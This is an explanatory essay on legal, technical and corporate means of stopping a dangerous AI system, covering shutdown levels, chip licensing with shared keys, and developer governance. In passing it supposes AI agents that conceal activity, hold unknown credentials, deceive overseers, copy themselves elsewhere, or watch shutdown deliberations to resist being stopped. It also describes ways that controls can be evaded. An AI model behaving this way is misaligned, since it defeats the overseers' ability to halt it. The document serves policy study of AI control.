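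The law can also assign the duty to stop a system to a company that is unable to do so. Under the EU AI Act, a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its "provider" and take over the original provider's duties. This works in the colocation case, where the firm that modified the system also has the machines. But if the original developer still hosts the modified system, the duty passes to a firm that can't access the servers. Perez criticises the Act for this mismatch.

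The developer cannot shut down open-weight copies either, so the inspectorate would have to find whoever runs a dangerous copy or owns the hardware. The largest open-weight models need racks of specialised chips, so copies that serve many users are likely to be in data centres, where an operator can turn them off. Smaller models run on laptops, and Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that shutting down a local device remotely requires some access to it and a user who hasn't disabled the mechanism. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that you would have to find every copy first.

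The sites that could run a model are harder to find than the companies that train models. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so these sites are smaller, less visible and more numerous. An inspectorate with a register of large training centres would miss most of them.

### Why cutting the power comes last

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses to an out-of-control system in six levels. Cutting the electricity is the highest level because it is the least precise and most costly response.

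1. The developer or the company using the system detects the problem. This fails if the system conceals its activity or nobody is watching closely.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system voluntarily and revokes its credentials. The agent may hold others that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model, which does not affect copies on machines it doesn't control.
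4. The data-centre operator shuts down the facility. If the operator is unwilling, a court order could compel it, but that takes time.
5. Network companies cut the facility's connections under compulsion. They have to block every path, and the legal powers to make them do so are untested or poorly suited to the task.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity. Backup power may keep the facility running, or the agent may be using computers outside American jurisdiction.

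A capable system may also hinder a stop, for instance by deceiving the people who would order it or by copying itself elsewhere.

The paper identifies five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. On backup power, it cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running.

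About 70 data centres in Virginia dropped off the grid in July 2024 after a high-voltage line failed, according to a Wall Street Journal report that alchristie reposts in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. In February 2025 another line in the state malfunctioned, and about 40 data centres switched to backup power simultaneously. Their equipment monitors the grid for disturbances and switches to backup supplies automatically, and it would probably respond to a deliberate cut in the same way.

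A utility can cut a data centre's grid supply, but the data centre can keep running on its own generators. Unless the order also covers the generators, the authorities need the operator's help or have to wait until the fuel runs out. This undermines the main attraction of cutting power, which is that it seems not to require the operator's cooperation.

Cutting power to many sites at once could also harm the grid, because a sudden fall in demand is dangerous. Each Virginia event removed less than 2,000 megawatts of demand, which the regional grid operator, PJM, managed by quickly reducing supply. Its head of operations worried about what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts disappeared. Disconnecting one building is a much smaller problem, but disconnecting every site that a large developer uses might remove close to that much demand.

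### The missing legal power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that under current law, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility in this kind of emergency. The rules date from a time when activity inside a computing facility was unlikely to endanger people thousands of miles away within hours. If private companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court, and an order might come too late.

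The conclusion applies to moderately dangerous systems running on hardware that someone can identify. According to the paper, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if a system threatened civilisation. But the moderate cases are the ones a legislature can sensibly write rules for, and in those an official who had to break the law to cut the power would have good reason to hesitate.

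When demand threatens to exceed supply, grid operators can already order utilities to disconnect some customers as a last resort. Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers* reports that Texas has told its regulators to set standards for disconnecting large power users, including data centres, during grid emergencies. So the equipment and trained staff largely exist, but the trigger is a shortage of electricity. A legislature could add AI emergencies as a trigger, though it would also have to deal with backup generators.

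NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* describes a proposed British amendment that would have let the government order the shutdown of an AI system, or of a data centre running one, if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the technology was compromised and likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government rejected a "kill switch" amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, arguing that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop their misuse elsewhere.

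That argument is strong for a model that runs abroad, since closing a British data centre would not affect it. It is weaker for an agent attacking hospitals from a building in Slough. Stopping that agent would be worthwhile even if others could still misuse the same model abroad.

### A duty to keep a stop at every site

Perez proposes "plural interruptibility" to deal with divided control. Every party that controls a point where an agent could be halted would have to maintain a working mechanism for stopping it and use that mechanism when ordered. A regulator could still hold the authority to order a stop. Tarn would have to be able to stop its model, each cloud firm to turn off the servers it rents to Tarn, and the shop to revoke its agent's access.

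No instrument in his survey requires this. The laws in force don't cover the servers a system runs on, the chips or the power supply, and none provides for halting a system at several sites at once. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have extended the shutdown duty to some operators of computing clusters. The EU AI Act requires companies to inform one another and the authorities about risks and incidents, with reporting deadlines measured in days, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

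Perez would therefore give the responsible agency an emergency power over cloud firms, companies that host models, and gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. An order would have to identify the activity, limit disruption to other users and state the agency's reasons. Unlike an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, it would lapse after a short period unless the agency again showed that it was necessary, and it would set conditions for restarting.

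Before deployment, the companies involved would also need a plan that bound each of them to do its part in a stop. Antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers had no such plan when they worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Participation was voluntary, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit." Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, thinks existing technical tools are unlikely to reliably stop a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, and he wants coordination in place before a crisis.

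More switches also give impostors more places to send forged commands, so Perez would require each recipient to verify who sent a command and whether the sender had authority to order that particular stop. A system separate from the agent would have to do this checking, so that the agent could not judge the command or disable the stop.

### Should the cloud firm or the regulator decide?

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 policy plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would call on compute providers (the companies that supply the machines) or developers to shut down a model in an emergency. Providers are technically able to do this, but they would lose revenue, so they might delay. Some also have a stake in the developer's success. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic and sell access to its models.

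One reply to the plan is that the regulator should control the switch itself, and companies should be able to sue for damages if it uses the switch needlessly. A regulator would not lose sales by using the switch, but the threat of damages could make it too cautious, since even a one-day shutdown of a large developer could be very costly.

Direct control would also require the regulator to be able to operate machines it does not own. Chips with built-in locks might eventually make that possible. For now, it is better for the regulator to decide on a stop and the cloud firm to carry it out, with a short deadline and a penalty for missing it. The firm could warn the regulator if the regulator had identified the wrong servers, but it could not refuse merely because Tarn was a good customer.

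### Credentials that others can refuse

Another approach is to leave the agent running and get everyone else to stop dealing with it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose an independent register that links every agent to a legally responsible person or company. Software would check an agent's authority each time the agent acted, and revoking that authority would serve as a "legal kill switch." They also argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

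In a simple version with expiring credentials, the shop would register its agent and receive a digitally signed credential stating who is responsible for the agent, what it may do, and when the credential expires, perhaps in an hour. When the agent asked a bank to make a payment, the bank would check the signature, the permission and the expiry time. If the inspectorate told the register to stop renewing the credential, every bank that makes this check would refuse the agent within an hour, without anyone having to find the server it runs on.

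Neither Tarn nor the shop could remove this power alone, because other companies' systems run the checks. The operator of the register could remove it by renewing the credential anyway, and the banks could weaken it by stopping their checks. The legislature could also abolish the register.

Companies can already do this on a smaller scale. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises them to give each agent workload an identity and use their cloud provider's existing controls to limit or revoke its access. These controls contain a company's own agents, but they are not an outside override because the company can switch them off.

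A credential works only where a service checks for it. An agent with a stolen human password may pass as a person, and an agent without a credential can still use websites that accept unregistered agents. The register can also certify the wrong agent. In the Brown paper's example, the agent created its new credentials under its firm's verified account, so a register that trusted the firm might have kept renewing them until the fraud was discovered. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits and treat empirical validation as an open question.

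### Many weak switches or one strong one

Several switches may be more or less reliable than one, depending on whether any of them can stop the system by itself. Suppose each switch works with probability *p*, and the switches fail independently. If any one of *n* switches is enough, the chance of stopping the system is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all of them have to work, it is *p*ⁿ. With five switches that each work 70 percent of the time, the chance is about 99.8 percent if any one is enough and 17 percent if all five are needed. A single switch that works 95 percent of the time is less reliable than the first arrangement but far more reliable than the second.

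Real systems combine shutdown routes that need only one party with routes that need several. Tarn can stop its model alone, or its two cloud firms can stop it together, so the inspectorate has two alternatives. If only one cloud firm acts, the other continues to run the model. Blocking a data centre's network connections also requires everyone who controls a connection to act, because one open path may be enough to keep the model reachable. Credential checks fall between these cases, since each bank that refuses an agent reduces the harm it can do, even if other banks don't check.

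The switches are also less independent than assumed. One cloud firm may control the servers, the chips and part of the network, so it could disable several switches at once by refusing to cooperate. If one statute creates the duty to maintain all the switches, Tarn's lobbyists need only get that statute repealed to end the duty.

Spreading the switches among several companies therefore protects the shutdown power much better against Tarn's engineers than against its lobbyists. A Tarn engineer who can bypass the company's own cut-off still cannot rewrite the controls at two cloud firms. Requiring every firm to obey the inspectorate would also make capture harder, because Tarn could not keep its model running by winning over one firm's managers unless that firm could run the whole service alone.

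The main difficulty is coordination, some of which can be done in advance through shared plans and regular drills. Drills would also help keep the shutdown power from going unused, which is a greater risk when each company expects another to act. For Tarn, the cloud firms would need to rehearse together. If one took an hour longer than the other to turn off its machines, the model could keep running on them for that hour.

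## Chips that need permission to run, and keys shared among several holders

Cloud firms and utilities can stop Tarn's model only if somebody orders them to and they obey. A chip that stopped by itself when its permission ran out would not depend on an order or a cooperative operator. Under a scheme called offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it has a valid signed licence, a short digital message that allows a fixed amount of use. The holder of the shutdown power, perhaps a regulator, stops the chip by declining to sign the next licence.

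### How a chip checks its licence

The scheme relies on digital signatures. The holder keeps a private key secret and can give the matching public key to anyone. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. A chip that contains only the public key can therefore recognise a genuine licence, and a thief who takes the chip apart will not find the key needed to forge one.

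Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the exchange between chip and holder:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero, so it cannot compute.
2. The chip generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and its owner passes the number to the holder.
3. The holder signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
4. The chip checks the signature against the public key in its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the chip adds a set amount to its allowance.
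5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

Tarn cannot use the same licence twice, because the chip's next request will contain a different nonce, which the old licence won't match.

An attacker with a laboratory might instead try to alter the circuit that does the checking. Petrie proposes building thousands of copies of this circuit into each chip. Each copy, or "security block," controls some small but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

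A simpler version could work on chips that already exist. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposes adding the check to firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. Each licence is for one chip, has a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles. The chip records the serial number in memory that its owner cannot easily rewrite, so it can reject any licence it has already used. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months, and a hardware version two to four years.

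*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a RAND design in which a chip whose licence has lapsed drops to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping completely.

### Withholding permission instead of sending an order

A stop signal has to reach the machine. Tarn could block one by unplugging a network cable, and as Petrie points out, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location. A licensed chip stops once its allowance runs out, so unplugging the cable would only hurt Tarn. Engineers call this design a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go.

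The two methods also fail in opposite ways. If a fire destroyed the inspectorate's offices, a model that shuts down only when it receives a signal would keep running and nobody could stop it, while a model on licensed chips would shut down although nobody wanted it to. Petrie would therefore make licences last for days, to allow time to restore communications or carry licences to the data centre by hand.

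The longer a licence lasts, the longer it can take to stop the chips. If Tarn's chips received a week's allowance on Monday morning and the inspectorate decided on Monday afternoon to stop them, they could run for almost another week. OpenAI's Control Room is far faster, and a weekly licence could have outlasted the July incident. Licensing is more useful against a developer that has disabled its own cut-off or shipped its chips abroad.

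The holder must also issue licences every week, which should help keep the power from falling into disuse. This protection is limited, because software would probably sign the licences automatically and the staff might go fifteen years without refusing one. The inspectorate could avoid this by occasionally refusing licences for a few chips as a drill.

A basic licence applies to a chip, whatever model is running on it, which seriously limits what Tarn's inspectorate can do. If the inspectorate withheld licences from one group of a cloud firm's chips, the firm could move Tarn's model to another group. Withholding licences from all the firm's chips would also cut off its other customers. Petrie suggests that later designs could tie a licence to particular model weights or approved kinds of work.

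Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious attempt at this. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduce the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, a British government research funder. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe the main component as a "guarantee processor" in a secure enclosure. It would check what the AI chip was doing against agreed rules, so a holder could forbid one kind of work and allow the rest. They consider adding such parts to existing machines as well as building them into new chips. But a device that judges what a chip is doing is harder to get right than one that only counts, and a mistake in its rules could block legitimate work or miss dangerous work.

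### What exists, and what Congress may require

Many of the parts are already on sale. Personal computers check a signature on their firmware before they start, and Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes both as related to AI chip licensing, but calls research on the AI version "nascent." According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 verifies its firmware and blocks older versions. Petrie infers that the chip has the main features his firmware scheme needs, though he couldn't tell how much secure memory was free for recording used licences. His two papers contain designs and cost estimates but no results from a working chip.

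Companies and legislators have made more progress on tracking chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects data from chips in data centres, including their location. Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot switch chips off, and thought it would do little against smuggling because customers could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026, however, Nvidia made it mandatory for foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia says the system covers more than 100,000 chips, but it hasn't said when it will enforce the requirement.

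The Chip Security Act would require chip tracking by law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

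The committee's text of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would count as such a mechanism, so Commerce could choose them instead of location signals. Rehman objects that an owner who knew when the inspectors were coming could move the evidence first.

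By early December the bill was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would help the US government locate chips, but it would not give anyone the power to stop them from running. The original bill left room for remote kill switches later, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. The committee's version requires the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That study could lead to a licensing requirement. Tracking would also help any future licensing authority, which would want to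 know a chip's location before renewing its licence.

### Dividing the signing key

Whoever holds the private key decides which chips run. *Resourced Authority* (2026) treats custody of the key as a basic assumption of any such scheme and suggests dividing it among representatives of several groups. If one official held the key, Tarn would need to capture only that official.

A threshold signature divides the key among *n* holders so that any *t* of them can sign but fewer cannot. The idea comes from a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Suppose the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each of five people receives a different point on the line. Any two can draw the line and read off the secret, but one person alone learns nothing about it. Determining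 a parabola takes three points, so replacing the line with a parabola gives a three-of-five rule.

In a threshold signature, each holder uses a share of the key to compute part of a signature, so the holders never have to assemble the key. Any three parts combine into an ordinary signature that the chip can check with one public key. Petrie also mentions a simpler arrangement in which the chip checks for separate signatures from, say, two-thirds of the approved regulators.

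Suppose Tarn's country gives shares to five holders: the inspectorate, a court, a university, an auditing firm and a foreign regulator. If each is available 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least three can sign is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991,

or about 99.1 percent. If all five had to sign, the chance would be only 59 percent.

Holders can also make mistakes. Suppose each of the five has a 2 percent chance per year of wrongly deciding to stop the model. If any one of them can order a stop, the yearly chance of a wrongful stop is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. If three have to agree, it falls to about 0.008 percent, or once in roughly 13,000 years. That figure is slightly too high, because it counts three separate mistakes in the same year as an agreement.

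With licences, holders stop the model by refusing to sign. If renewal takes *t* signatures out of *n*, then *n* − *t* + 1 refusals are enough to prevent it. For the five holders, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that force a stop | Chance that enough holders are available to renew | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 59.0% | 9.6% |
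| 4 | 2 | 91.9% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 3 | 99.1% | 0.008% |
| 2 | 4 | 99.95% | 0.00008% |
| 1 | 5 | 99.999% | 0.0000003% |

The left-hand column also shows how many holders Tarn would have to persuade to keep its model running against the wishes of the rest. If one signature were enough, wrongful stops would almost never happen, but Tarn could keep the model running indefinitely with the support of just one of the five holders. Requiring three signatures protects fairly well against both dangers.

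Even a 99.1 percent chance of renewal is too low for a one-day licence, because renewal would fail about three days a year. If licences lasted two days and the holders tried to renew them every day, the model would stop only after two failures in a row, about once in 37 years. This estimate assumes that absences on one day don't affect the chance of absences the next, but a holder who is ill or on holiday today is more likely than usual to be missing tomorrow.

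The five holders' mistakes would also be correlated, because they would read the same news and might all believe the same forged intelligence report. Suppose each holder still has a 2 percent chance of error per year, but a quarter of that chance comes from a shared cause that misleads all five at once. Under the three-of-five rule, the chance of a wrongful stop rises from 0.008 percent to about 0.5 percent, about 65 times higher. Under the one-of-five rule, it falls from 9.6 percent to about 7.8 percent, because more of the mistakes happen together.

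Adding more holders of the same kind would hardly reduce that 0.5 percent. It would help more to choose holders who get their evidence from different sources, use different signing equipment and owe their jobs to different people. Five officials appointed by the same minister are closer to one holder than to five, and Tarn's lobbyists would treat them almost as one.

### Unanimous and unilateral committees

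*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on AI and human extinction, considers the two extreme rules for how a committee overseeing an AI system could shut it down. Some systems might require every member's consent, while others might allow any one member to order a shutdown.

The case for letting each member act alone is that groups accept different risks. One group might accept some danger to the public to pursue a political goal that the others don't share. If any member can stop the system, the committee can take only the risks that all its members accept. *ARCHES* also describes a scenario in which two rival laboratories give each other some control over how they use a new technology. Each would then have less reason to fear the other, and so less reason to race.

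But members who doubted the system might shut it down so often that it became useless. The report also warns that a malicious actor could threaten to shut the system down once a society depended on it. It therefore proposes giving access only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and making that access revocable if anyone suspected abuse.

That condition is hard to reconcile with a power that nobody can easily remove, because somebody has to be able to expel a bad holder. Threshold keys partly solve this. The other holders can issue themselves new shares of the same key and exclude the bad holder, without changing the public key in the chips. But the old shares still work with one another, so under a three-of-five rule, any three people who kept theirs could still sign. Replacing holders one at a time is safe only if the departing and remaining holders delete their old shares.

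*ARCHES* raises another problem that voting rules don't solve. A member who suspects the system is dangerous may hesitate to propose a shutdown, because the system might learn of the proposal and make itself harder to stop before the committee votes. *ARCHES* therefore recommends that such committees be able to meet where the system cannot observe them. A rule that lets one member act alone avoids the wait for a vote but leads to many more wrongful stops.

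### Weapon locks, two-key missiles and the internet's root key

Governments have used coded locks for decades so that whoever holds a weapon still needs permission to use it. Around 1960, American nuclear weapons sat on the aircraft of European allies, and little prevented an ally from taking one. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, known as permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe. A locked weapon will not arm until someone enters a code that higher command releases, and later versions of the lock disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

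The people who operate a weapon may care more about speed than about the lock. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the US Air Force kept the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. If Blair was right, the locks were in place but gave no protection. The same could happen with Tarn's chips if the holders issued ten-year licences.

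Britain and the United States shared control of the Thor missiles stationed in England from 1959 to 1963. British crews operated the missiles, an American officer controlled the arming of the warheads, and each side had its own key. Launching an armed missile required both governments, so either could prevent it. This two-of-two rule suits a weapon because not launching it is almost always the right decision. It suits Tarn's model less well, because switching the model off by default is also dangerous if hospitals depend on it.

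The closest working precedent for renewable licences is the internet's root key. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine. Those signatures form a chain that starts with a single key kept by ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system. Since 2010, ICANN has normally held four ceremonies a year, alternating between sites in Virginia and California. At these ceremonies, which ICANN broadcasts, staff sign the keys that the system will need for the next few months. Each site has seven trusted outsiders, and at least three have to take part before staff can use the root key. If the ceremonies stopped, the signatures would eventually expire and computers that check them would reject the answers.

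The ceremonies show that a group of volunteers from several countries can keep renewing something the world depends on, but renewal can be disrupted. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later, when the pandemic prevented the volunteers from travelling, ICANN had them take part remotely and produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. That was sensible for the internet because everybody at the ceremony wants the signatures. But if Tarn's holders did the same, they would be unable to stop its chips for nine months.

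### Who can still remove the lock

When firmware enforces the licensing, the chip maker can remove the lock. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any firmware that carries the maker's signature. The maker could therefore issue an update that replaced the regulator's key or deleted the check, which would bypass any rule requiring approval from three of five key holders. Petrie warns that somebody could also steal the maker's signing key or persuade an employee to add a backdoor.

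The maker might also remove the lock by accident. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, and within weeks it mistakenly released a driver that removed the limit on one of them. A chip can block faulty firmware by storing the number of the oldest version it may load. But the faulty version still works until the owner raises that number, and an owner who wants to escape the lock won't raise it. Chips could also require the key holders' signatures on all firmware, in addition to the maker's, but this would slow down urgent security fixes.

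Petrie's hardware version puts the public key permanently in the circuits, where no update can change it. The maker could still leave the lock out of its next chip or hide a flaw in this one, so Petrie wants auditors to examine the design and take apart a sample of finished chips. Because the public key can't be changed, a thief who obtained the private key could license the chips forever, and if every copy of the private key were lost, the chips would be useless. Petrie proposes backups in several places, a quorum of holders and a different key for each batch of chips.

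Parliament could not remove this lock from the chips by repealing a law, but it could order the key holders to sign licences large enough to last for the life of the chip. Tarn's lobbyists could therefore still press Parliament to end the outside control.

Tarn could also avoid the lock by using older chips, or new ones from a maker that doesn't install it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the share of computing power outside such controls will shrink as new chips spread. Petrie's 2025 paper cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would make up half the total after ten months and an eighth after thirty. But the old chips would still exist, and an eighth of the world's supply would be far more than Tarn needed to serve its customers. For several years, licensing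 would do more to limit an uncooperative developer's growth than to stop it from operating.

Finally, owners could hoard licences. Under the firmware scheme, Tarn's cloud firms might save unused licences to use if the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that each chip prove it has used its old licences before receiving more. In the hardware version, each licence works only for one particular nonce, so owners cannot stockpile licences in the same way, and the main safeguard is to keep each licence small.

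### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia publicly objected in August 2025, under pressure from two governments. American lawmakers had proposed the Chip Security Act, and China's Cyberspace Administration had summoned the company to ask whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors."

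Reber argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors," because anyone who gained control of it could disable chips in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. He says good security uses several layers so that no single fault can bring a system down. He accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the user chooses them, but compares a hardware switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also thinks such switches would destroy trust in American technology.

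Much of this is an argument against secret switches that work by remote command. Offline licensing needs neither secrecy nor a channel through which a hacker could send an "off" signal. A legislature could limit licensing to the large chips in AI data centres and exempt medical scanners. Reber's point about a single fault is stronger, since the theft or loss of the signing key would affect every chip that relied on it. Requiring a quorum of key holders and using separate keys for each batch of chips would reduce that risk but not remove it.

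Petrie's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to read them. The government split each chip's key between two agencies, but both belonged to the same government, and the split did not by itself win the public's trust. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. An AI chip lock could have a similar flaw. Petrie's thousands of separate blocks protect well against physical tampering, but if every block had the same design error, one trick might work on all of them, so he would mix several designs in each chip.

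Engineering cannot satisfy the objection about consent. Reber approves of controls that the user can turn off, but a lock that Tarn could turn off would not be an outside override. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the question. Foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can disable, but Petrie suggests that licensing might let chip makers sell to buyers whom export controls now exclude.

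Five months before Reber's post, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued for chips that check their surroundings and shut down or limit themselves in an unauthorised place. It claimed only that such features would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not that they would be perfectly secure. By that standard, a lock that a well-funded laboratory could defeat on a few chips would still be worth having. An override meant to stop a determined developer has to meet a higher standard, because a few thousand unlocked chips might be enough to keep a dangerous model running.

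*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the main objection to remote disablement as political, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them. Tarn's government might welcome locks if it held the keys but reject identical locks if the keys were in Washington. Holders from several countries could share the keys, as some treaty proposals envisage, but each country would also need to make sure that the chips did not contain an undisclosed second public key.

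## Company charters, trusts, golden shares and contracts that bind a developer

Sharing signing keys among several countries would require new chips and probably a treaty. A developer can bind itself sooner by giving an outsider power through its corporate documents or a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done some of this.

A company can normally reverse its own decisions. Its directors and shareholders can even vote to amend its charter, the founding document that it files with a state and that sets out who elects the directors. A developer's promise to obey a safety overseer is therefore secure only if somebody outside the company has to agree before the developer can drop it. The scope of that outsider's power also matters, because some outsiders can stop a model themselves while others can only choose the people who could.

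| Instrument | What the holder can do | Can the holder halt a release? | Who can change the arrangement | Cheapest way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove most directors | Only through those directors | Reportedly the founders and employees together | Keep one board seat out of the Trust's control |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Require safety measures | Yes | The Foundation, after notifying two attorneys general | Appoint lenient members |
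| Golden share | Veto listed decisions | If releases are on the list | The company, with the holder's consent | Persuade the government to waive its veto |
| Irrevocable power of attorney | Act in the developer's name | If the document covers it | Both parties together | Lock the holder out and risk a lawsuit |
| Key escrow | Withhold a key that the model needs | Yes, for copies that need the key | The parties to the contract | Keep a spare copy |
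| White House Accord | Audit and report | No | Each company for itself | Stop complying |

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, for a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees should be independent enough to weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so Anthropic's managers can't simply replace them.

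According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering lets the Trust elect and remove directors but gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) claims that the Trust can stop company decisions, but the other accounts of the prospectus describe no such veto. To halt a release, the Trust would probably need directors willing to vote for a halt. It could not give them orders, because directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. If they refused, the Trust could replace them, but the model might be released before the new directors met.

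The Trust's majority depends on a single seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in October, before the company listed its shares. The Trust could appoint four of the seven directors, but it had left one of those seats empty and so lost its majority. That left three directors from the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

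Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Trust's share elects four of the seven directors. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three of them freely but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the fourth, and the founders will probably control that committee. HeadTopics is only an aggregator, but its account gets some support from a Reuters report in The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*, which says that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee. If HeadTopics is right, the Trust can't be sure of a majority in a dispute with the founders.

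The founders also gained a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found that this share, called Class F, was absent from the first draft and added in a later one. The seven co-founders hold it through a company and decide by majority how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If they can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to those of the other shareholders.

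This share has no fixed end date. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears. The Trust would then be much stronger, but that could be decades away.

### Who can change the Trust

From the start, Anthropic gave shareholders a way to overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes a supermajority of shareholders as a check on the trustees. The required majority grows over time because the commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful. Anthropic's own account referred to "sufficiently large supermajorities" without giving a percentage.

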